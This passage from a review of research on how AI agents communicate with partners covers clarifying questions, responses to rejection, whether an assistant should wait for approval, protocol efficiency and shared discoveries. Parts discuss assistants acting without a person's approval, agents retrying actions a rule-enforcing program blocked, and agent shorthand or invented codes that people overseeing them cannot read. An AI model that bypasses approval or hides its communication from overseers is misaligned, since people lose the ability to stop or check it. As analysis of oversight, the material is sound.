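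Suppose the route through Ben's passage takes ten turns if the passage is open, and the other route takes twelve. Using the passage has a loss of 0 if it is open and 1 if it is blocked. The other route has a loss of 0.2 if the passage is open and 0 if it is blocked. The other route is safer because its worst loss is 0.2, so the regret is 0.2. If both routes took ten turns, the regret would be zero, and Ada wouldn't need to know why Ben refused.

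In one of the researchers' examples, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Across 43 planning tasks, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered before they submitted a plan, and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't matter.

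Tang and colleagues also studied what happens after a rejection. In 79 sessions, 19 people had facts that a planning agent lacked, and they accepted or rejected its plans. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies left out the fact the agent needed to correct the plan. An ordinary language model playing the same role left it out 7% of the time. Tests with simulated partners can therefore make recovery look easier than it is with people.

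The researchers then built a simulated partner that withheld the correcting fact about as often as people did. They used it to test four models, each of which could revise its plan twice:

| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Unworkable final plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
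| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

GLM-5.3 Flash often recovered after a rejection even though it asked almost no questions, because a rejection shows that something is wrong and often which part of the plan failed. The other three models' final results were almost the same, though their first plans differed a great deal. Scoring only the final plan would hide this difference, which matters because a partner can't always catch a bad plan before somebody carries it out.

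Most of the recovery came on small tasks. On the eight easiest, three of the four models ended with almost no loss. On 17 large tasks, all four still averaged a loss of at least 0.77 after revising.

Agents also repeat rejected proposals without changing anything. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that blocks AI agents' actions when they break a rule. The small model Qwen3.5-2B tried each blocked action about 1.9 times when the program only refused it, and 1.4 times when the program also gave feedback about the refusal. Across all the models tested, feedback reduced the number of blocked attempts from 983 to 719. It also raised the share of cases in which agents met the missing requirement and completed the action from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

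Proposing a rejected action again makes sense when something has changed, such as the wording, the timing or the facts. An agent that repeats a request to the same partner when nothing has changed is assuming that the first refusal was a mistake.

When a refusal reflects what the partner wants, asking why may not lead to agreement. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) includes a role-play in which an agent invites someone on a weekend trip. After a refusal, Qwen asked about the other person's commitments in 3 of 15 conversations and DeepSeek in none. With a method called TMI, these numbers rose to 9 and 5. But the other person turned down all four new invitations that took those commitments into account.

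### When the listener can't decide

A partner may also know too little to accept or refuse a proposed action. In *Generating Information-Sharing Subdialogues in Expert-User Consultation*, a paper from the mid-1990s, Chu-Carroll and Carberry give a rule for when the partner should start a short exchange of information, called an *information-sharing subdialogue*, before answering.

In their example, a student tells an advising program that Logic is a better choice than Algorithms because Dr. Smith is teaching it. The program knows that Dr. Smith usually teaches Logic, but also believes that he is going on sabbatical. It follows these steps:

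1. It judges each supporting reason, and marks it as accepted, rejected or uncertain. Here, it is uncertain whether Dr. Smith will teach the course.
2. It judges the proposal as if every uncertain reason were true. In this case, it would accept that Logic is better.
3. It judges the proposal again without the uncertain reasons. Now it can't decide.
4. If both judgements are "accept" or both are "reject", it gives that answer and doesn't ask anything. Otherwise, it starts a subdialogue.

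The program has to choose what to talk about. It looks for the smallest set of uncertain reasons that could settle the matter, starting with those that are easiest to resolve. If they can't settle it, the program discusses the proposal itself. What it then says depends on what it knows:

| What the listener knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| One objection is all that prevents it from accepting | State the objection and invite the partner to answer it |
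| Neither the partner's reasons nor any objection | Ask why |
| A weaker objection, but not the partner's reasons | Ask why and state the objection |
| A weaker objection and the partner's reasons | Say that it is unsure and state the objection |

The sabbatical is the only obstacle, so the program asks, "Isn't Dr. Smith going on sabbatical next year?" The student can agree, say that Dr. Smith has postponed it, or explain that he will teach during it. If the answer raises a new doubt, the program can apply the same rule to that doubt.

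In another example, a travel agent suggests moving two travellers from USAir to American Airlines. When the customer asks why, the agent explains that it may be hard to get seats together on USAir. The customer doubts that the travellers care about sitting together and stays with USAir. If the customer had simply said no, the agent wouldn't have learned that the seating didn't matter and might have suggested a third airline for the same reason.

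Chu-Carroll and Carberry illustrated their rule with dialogues and didn't test it with users. The rule avoids questions that can't affect the answer, which is also the purpose of the regret measure. But it doesn't account for how much is at stake, so it would lead to a discussion over a trivial choice if the listener was unsure.

### Should the agent ask for approval at all?

An agent that asks for approval gives its partner a chance to stop a mistake. But the partner may also stop a good action because it doesn't know what the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) analyses this choice. An AI assistant and a person have the same payoff, and each observes something about the situation. The assistant can act at once, drop the action or wait for the person's decision. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the assistant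 off.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' earlier version of the game, the person knows everything the assistant knows, so a rational person can always make the decision. Garber and colleagues show that this changes when the assistant has private information.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version: legacy code on 1.0 or modern code on 2.0. Only the assistant knows which type it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

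| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. The two can't exchange messages, apart from the request for approval and the answer.

- **The assistant always waits.** A person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.
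- **The assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code.** The person again approves only with version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

The second policy is the best available. If the assistant always waited for approval, it would miss the +3 from running legacy code on version 1.0, because the person would refuse for fear of a crash. Running legacy code without approval sometimes loses points, but only 1. A request for approval also lets the person know that the code is modern, since the assistant asks only about modern code.

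### When one partner knows at least as much

Garber and colleagues call an agent's observation *redundant* if it reveals nothing about the situation beyond what the partner's observation already reveals. They prove two results:

- If the assistant's observation is redundant, always waiting for approval is an optimal policy.
- If the person's observation is redundant, never waiting is an optimal policy.

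The better-informed partner can make the decision in either case, even if neither knows everything. If Ben could see both sides of the board, Ada could submit every move for his approval without loss, as long as approval used no turns. The results also assume that the person is rational, that each partner understands the other's policy, and that there is only one decision.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the person at first knows only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. The best assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If the person knows the exact version, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking and asks only about the other. The average payoff rises to 4/3 because the person can make better use of those requests.

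### What communication does to deference

As in the earlier models, messages that carry no penalty can't hurt partners who play optimally. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always waiting for approval. In the file example, it would say which type of code it had, the person would approve it only if it matched, and the average payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the person can report everything instead, the assistant never needs to wait. It would learn the version and run the code only if it matched, and the average payoff would again be 2.

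A limited set of messages can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant can make three different observations, two of them rare. With no messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it can wait only in the rare cases, use the messages to say which one has occurred, and act alone the rest of the time. With three messages, it can describe every case and always wait again. (With the payoffs they print for this game, always waiting is equally good when there are two messages. Reducing two small losses from 1 to 0.75 removes the tie and makes the example work.)

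These policies give the highest payoff by definition, but an assistant that doesn't wait may still be a concern. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in a model may not include everything the person cares about. A person may also want to keep the power to stop the assistant in case its goals are wrong. Designers then have to decide how much expected payoff to give up for that control.

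### When the person misses the warning

A request for approval works as a warning only if the person understands it as one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot can detect whether the shelf is damaged, but its operator can't. Grabbing the item is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the operator puts the chance of damage at 30%.

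An operator who learns nothing from the robot's request expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she lets it go ahead. If the robot expects this, it has no reason to ask, because asking lowers the payoff by 100 and doesn't change her decision. It carries out the action even when it knows the shelf is damaged, although both of them would be better off if she stopped it.

If they agree that the robot asks only when it has found damage, she knows to stop the action when it asks. The robot isn't sure what she values, and thinks there is a 50% chance she would want to stop the action if she knew about the damage. The agreement is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points on average. The robot should ask about a damaged shelf as long as it thinks the chance she would want to stop the action is above 100/840, or about 12%.

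Tong shows that repeated play can also solve the problem. The operator may see enough bad results to become more cautious, or the robot may ask in one round so that she pays closer attention in the next. If she learns from bad results, some accidents happen first. A robot that can send a full message could avoid these accidents by explaining in its request that the shelf is damaged.

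## How much do the rules of communication change a team's efficiency?

A communication protocol is the set of rules on who may say what, when, in what form and with what penalty. In the tabletop puzzle, changing who could volunteer facts and who could ask for them greatly affected success. Researchers have also varied how much one message can hold, who opens the conversation, who makes the final decision and how long the partners work together. Some of these changes reduce a team's steps by a few per cent, while others let a team solve problems its members almost never solve alone.

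### What to count

Five measures of efficiency are common:

- **Turns** are the number of times that players act or hand over control.
- **Messages** are the number of times that they say something.
- **Tokens** measure how much text the agents produce, often including private reasoning that they don't send.
- **Steps relative to the optimum** compare the team's steps with the fewest that would have been enough. If Ada and Ben take four turns in their four-square maze, they take twice the minimum.
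- **Relative reward** is the team's reward as a percentage of what someone with all the information could earn. That may be the true maximum, which an exact solver can calculate, or the score of a single agent that sees everything.

Two measures can rank the same protocols in opposite orders. Ben's one sentence cuts the average from four turns to two, so talking is more efficient than silence when measured in turns but less efficient when measured in messages.

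The order can also depend on how researchers score failures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, had three agents divide ten jobs among themselves without exceeding limits on time, money and other resources. Each agent knew only part of those limits. The researchers compared the group with one agent that saw everything. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, when it could use a solver and a calculator:

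| Measure | Three agents in discussion | One agent with all the information |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that kept within the limits | 91.7% | 40.0% |
| Score if a plan that breaks a limit earns nothing | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Score if such a plan earns partial credit | 64.5 | 70.5 |

Both scores are percentages of the maximum. The group nearly always produced a workable plan, but its workable plans averaged only about 65, compared with about 90 for the single agent's. The strict score makes sense if nobody will check the plan before carrying it out, but partial credit is more informative if someone can remove the jobs that don't fit.

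### One step or a whole route

The maze agent that remembered refusals could ask its partner for only one step at a time. In their follow-up, Chen, Zhao and colleagues let players move several squares before handing over control. A player can also mark on the board the route they would like their partner to take next, which the researchers call a *multi-step intent*. Both players see the treasure in this version, so only their walls are private.

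The agent plans by playing imaginary games, as before. Reaching the treasure earns 100 points and every step loses one. The agent also gets a bonus for landing on a square in its partner's route. The bonus is 1 for the last square, and each earlier square is worth λ times the one after it, where λ is below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the route has five squares. The bonuses are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, which add up to 4.10. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for each step leaves −0.90. If the agent could reach the last square in three steps by another path, it would get only the final bonus and end up with −2, so it follows its partner's route. If it could get there in one step, it would end up with 0, so it takes the shortcut. (These figures leave out a small discount for later rewards.) The partner's request can therefore make the agent take a longer path, whereas in the earlier agent a suggestion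 could only break a tie. But a bonus is never larger than the penalty for a step, so the agent can't gain by wandering along the route.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared four agents, each playing with a copy of itself. They used every combination of start and treasure in three 9×9 mazes, with ten games for each:

- A simple *heuristic* agent followed the shortest route it believed in and handed over control when a wall blocked it. One move in five was random, to help it out of dead ends.
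- A search agent ignored its partner's requests.
- Another search agent used one-step requests to break ties.
- The new search agent used whole routes.

The heuristic agent reached the treasure within 1,000 steps in 88% of games, and all three search agents did so in over 99%. Of the three, the agent that used whole routes needed the fewest steps and the fewest changes of control. The heuristic agent did well in easy mazes but got stuck when both players faced a wall at the same square.

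This comparison overstates the value of the longer message, because the new agent also makes more use of what it receives. Another test comes closer to isolating the message's effect. The agent averaged 46.3 steps and 18.0 changes of control when it got a bonus only for the first square of the route, and 44.2 and 17.1 when it got bonuses for the whole route. Knowing the rest of the route therefore reduced both by about 5%.

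Eighteen university students then played three rounds with each of three agents. The table compares the other two with the agent that used whole routes:

| Measure | Heuristic agent | One-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Median steps | 1.5 more | 11.5 more |
| Median changes of control | 12 more | 5 more |
| Success rate | 18.5 points lower | 5.6 points lower |

The whole-route agent did best on every measure, but the order of the other two depends on what one counts. The heuristic agent needed 10 fewer steps than the one-step agent and 7 more changes of control. If each change of control delays the players by more than about 1.4 steps, the one-step agent is more efficient. (This is only approximate, because one can't strictly add medians.)

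Each agent had 54 rounds, and the gaps in success were ten rounds and three rounds. The three-round gap, between whole routes and single steps, could easily be chance, so the evidence that people do better with whole routes is weak. However, the students rated the whole-route agent best for mental demand, effort, frustration, performance and satisfaction.

Some students also used the routes in a way the designers hadn't planned. Routes were meant as requests, but the game had no message for saying that a player was trapped, so these students marked the squares around a closed room to show that they were stuck inside.

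### Signalling with moves alone

In their version of the maze, Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed messages altogether. The seeker, who alone knows where the treasure is, plans a route and follows it until a wall gets in the way. It then makes some extra moves as a signal. For example, it might go up and down three times to ask the helper to move up. The helper responds as follows:

1. It looks at the squares that the seeker visited and finds the shortest path between the first and the last.
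2. It removes that path from the seeker's moves and treats the rest as a signal.
3. It compares the signal with a pattern it has learned for each direction, and chooses the direction that matches best. It leaves out any move that its own walls rule out.

The helper learned the patterns from 100 recorded games in ten 9×9 mazes. During training it could ask whether a sequence of moves was a request for a particular direction, and the seeker answered yes or no. The researchers then tested it in new mazes of two sizes. They compared it with a helper that moved at random and with one that the seeker could tell directly which move it wanted:

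| Difference in success rate | 9×9 mazes | 12×12 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent signals compared with random help | 61.5% higher | 72.8% higher |
| Silent signals compared with direct requests | 3.9% lower | 7.5% lower |

If these are percentage points, random help succeeded in at most 35% of games in the small mazes and 20% in the large ones.

Silent signals came close to direct requests partly because the direct requests were limited. The seeker could name only the next move it wanted, and couldn't describe its walls or say where the treasure was, so the result doesn't show that moves can replace conversation. The success rate also doesn't count the moves spent on signalling. Going up and down three times takes six moves, while a direct request takes none.

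Misunderstandings had lasting effects, as they did for the agent that recorded refusals. If the helper doesn't make the move the seeker wanted, the seeker assumes the helper has a wall there and plans around it from then on. Compared with random help, silent signals reduced the number of walls the seeker recorded by about half in the small mazes and 70% in the large ones. They also cut the rate of errors in that record by more than half.

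### Who speaks first

Partners who use ordinary language have to settle their own conventions, and whoever speaks first has a strong influence on them. In the half-hidden maze that Davidson and colleagues designed, o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini did better when o3 opened. That comparison was part of a larger study of 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier, which measured how much a model loses when it has to work with a partner. Each model faced 6×6 mazes in three conditions:

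- It solved the maze alone with the full map.
- It solved the maze alone with two partial maps that together showed everything.
- It worked with a copy of itself, and each copy had one of the partial maps.

The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go. A pair that stops two squares short on an eight-square route scores 0.75, and a pair that ends farther away than it started has a negative score.

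Most models scored above 0.5 with the full map, and about half were nearly perfect. Splitting the map in two significantly lowered scores for about a third of the models. Working with a copy of themselves significantly lowered scores for almost all models, although the two copies together had the same information as the single model. Davidson and colleagues call this loss the *collaboration gap*. It was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano.

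In one failed game, two copies of Grok 3 identified squares by coordinates, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. Neither agent noticed the problem when they compared the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), because those coordinates are the same in either order.

Conversation may not account for the whole gap. A model working alone wrote out its full route and could review it before submitting. A pair had to agree on one move at a time, could not take a move back, and lost the game if it walked into a wall. The instructions in both conditions also told the players to hurry, which could have discouraged pairs from comparing maps before they moved. A fairer test would let pairs discuss and review a complete route too.

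A strong partner did not fully make up for a weak one. Pairs that combined o3 with a weaker model scored lower than two copies of o3, even though o3 could have blocked every bad move. In another test, two copies of a weak model started the game, and o3 replaced one of them after two, four, six or eight turns. The later o3 joined, the less it helped. Since a single opening message from o3 had already produced a large improvement, a team with only one strong model should generally let it speak first.

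Results depended on which models were paired as well as on how strong they were. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did no better with the stronger GPT-4.1 than with a copy of itself, but it did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a related model. Grok 3 mini kept most of its high score with a range of partners, and it was unusually willing to challenge mistakes. When a partner wrongly objected to one of Grok's moves, Grok went back over the squares around them, asked whether they now agreed, and got the partner to correct itself.

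### Who decides

Wang and colleagues gave their agents two kinds of task. In one, two agents plan a menu for two guests, and either can accept the other's proposal. Each agent knows roughly half of the ingredients in stock. In the numerical version, each also knows how highly one guest rates every dish. In the verbal version, each has an incomplete written description of both guests, with details such as allergies and favourite cuisines.

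In the other task, dividing up jobs, one agent is the leader and two are workers. Each agent knows how good it is at each job, its own resources and part of a shared budget. All three can discuss and propose plans, but only the leader can end the discussion and submit a plan, even if the workers object.

Discussions last for up to six rounds, and a plan that breaks a limit scores zero. These are GPT-5.1's scores without a solver or calculator, as percentages of the maximum:

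| Task | Agents in discussion | One agent with all the information |
|---|---|---|
| Menus, preferences as numbers | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Menus, preferences in words | 56.0 | 90.7 |
| Dividing jobs, leader decides | 80.3 | 91.7 |

The researchers switched off the models' internal thinking to make the comparison fair, although the agents still wrote out some reasoning. The scores may therefore understate what the models can do, especially on tasks that need careful arithmetic.

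When the agents had to rely on words, they scored 56.0, mainly because 40% of their menus broke the rules. With partial credit for those menus, the score rises to 79.9. The valid menus averaged about 93, slightly more than the single agent's score, which suggests that misunderstanding the guests wasn't the main problem. Most of the invalid menus needed more ingredients than were in stock, even though the stock was given in numbers in both versions. Perhaps the agents spent so much of the conversation on the guests that they neglected the ingredients, but the researchers didn't test this.

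For the division of jobs, Wang and colleagues also tried giving every agent all the information and letting them discuss it. This helps to separate the loss from having to exchange facts from the effect of discussion itself:

| Model | Private information, discussion | All the information, no discussion | All the information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
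| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

All four models did better with discussion when everyone had the facts. In one example, an agent working alone calculated that three jobs would take seven units of time, then assigned them all to a worker who had only six. In the group, the worker rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits. But the agent working alone had only one round to decide, so some of the benefit may come from having several attempts.

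The scores don't show whether letting a leader decide helps. The menu task has no leader, but it also has fewer agents and a different problem. Testing this would require running the same division of jobs with and without a leader.

An agent that makes the decision can also ignore good advice. When GPT-5.1 agents had a solver for dividing up jobs, the solver's last suggestions would have scored 96.7 on average. The plans the agents submitted averaged 76.1 and never matched the solver's suggestion exactly. The agents tended to redo the calculation themselves and get a worse answer.

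### Sharing discoveries over a long task

Agents that start with the same information soon acquire private information as they work, because each tries different things. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested whether it helps to share these discoveries while the work is still going on. Their teams consisted of identical agents with no leader and no assigned roles. The agents wrote to a shared log and followed a few rules:

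- Each agent had to claim a different approach before starting.
- It had to post useful results with evidence, including failures.
- It could adopt a teammate's approach only if the results were clearly better, and then had to keep some variation of its own.

The last rule is meant to stop a group from settling on one idea too early, as was the HiddenBench protocol in which agents were asked for reasons to doubt the favourite.

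The table compares these teams with agents that worked independently. For the shape-packing task, it shows the best result from 20 teams of three and the best from 60 agents working alone, so both groups have 60 agents.

| Task | Model | Teams | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzle games, three agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6% solved | 1.4% solved |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games, five agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% solved | 2.2% solved |
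| Packing shapes into a rectangle, 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.945 | 0.883 |
| Shrinking a program that reads digits, four agents, 96 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,957 bytes | 3,160 bytes |
| Tasks on a command line, two agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% solved | 62.4% solved |

In every row, the independent agents are scored by their best attempt. The puzzle games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules. The test is easy for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so Park and colleagues chose a weaker model to leave room for improvement. The teams' gains came from only four of the 25 games, but some of those gains were very large. In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

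On the packing task, one agent thought of placing each shape where it would touch as many others as possible. Its version was slow, and the score hardly improved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without looking at the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to search more positions. A third agent also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. These changes led to a new record, above the previous best of 0.894.

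### Why sharing can save so much time

Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would take one hour on the first stage and five on the second, while agent B would take four hours on the first and two on the second. Either agent would need six hours alone. If A shares its result after the first hour and B continues from there, they finish in three hours.

Let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent i would take for stage j. The fastest of several independent agents needs minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ, because the same agent has to complete every stage. A team that shares its progress needs Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ, because a different agent can be the fastest at each stage. The team's time is never longer than the fastest independent agent's.

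Park and colleagues also consider the case where each agent makes breakthroughs at random at an average rate λ. A team of k agents then takes m/(kλ) on average to complete m stages, so doubling the team halves the time. But if the agents copy each other so much that they pursue only g different lines of work, the average time rises to m/(gλ), so five agents who all pursue the same line of work take as long as one.

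The model assumes that agents can recognise progress and share it without delay. In the first three tasks, they could check their progress as they worked, by completing a level or getting a score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test, the official check came only after the agents had finished, and the earlier checks were often incomplete. Without reliable progress to build on, the task in effect has one stage, and the formula predicts no gain.

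The two independent agents also had an advantage there, because they could submit two solutions and needed only one to be right, while the team could submit only one. Even so, the difference was only about one and a half tasks out of 89, so the result is better described as a tie than a win for working alone.

### When working alone is better

A team uses some of its time and text on messages before it gains anything from them. In the puzzle games, independent agents were ahead until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. In the 96-hour task, the team was behind for about the first hour and passed the best human result of 2,461 bytes after about 20 hours.

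When Park and colleagues gave a team of five only as many moves in total as one agent normally gets, the team did worse than a single agent in both games they tested. Each member needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing.

A team's token efficiency depends on whether it is compared with the same number of independent agents or with enough of them to match its success rate. By the end of the puzzle games, teams had produced nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. But matching the success rate of a team of five would take 33 independent agents, which would produce 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

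### Shorthand and invented codes

Partners who work together for a long time have a reason to shorten their messages. Suppose that agreeing on a code takes 300 tokens and each message in the code saves 15. The code reduces the total number of tokens only after 20 messages, so it makes sense for a long project but not for a short exchange. The experiments with a compact manual and with coded commitments in Minecraft, described earlier, both showed that codes can save a lot of text or time.

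Even ordinary English can become hard to follow. One entry in the log of the 96-hour task begins, "Adopted peer rank6 head after measured 1970-byte/99.42% sealed frontier". The agent had adopted a teammate's design for the last layer of the program because a 1,970-byte version had read 99.42% of the hidden test images correctly. Its teammates could use this entry immediately, but a person checking the log would need a glossary, and token counts don't include the time that person spends.

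Other agents have developed codes from scratch by practising a task together. According to a review by Davidson and colleagues, people often can't read these codes, which can also carry information inefficiently. The codes tend to work only for the partners and tasks that produced them. The patterns learned by the silent helper in the maze would likewise be of little use with a seeker that signalled differently.
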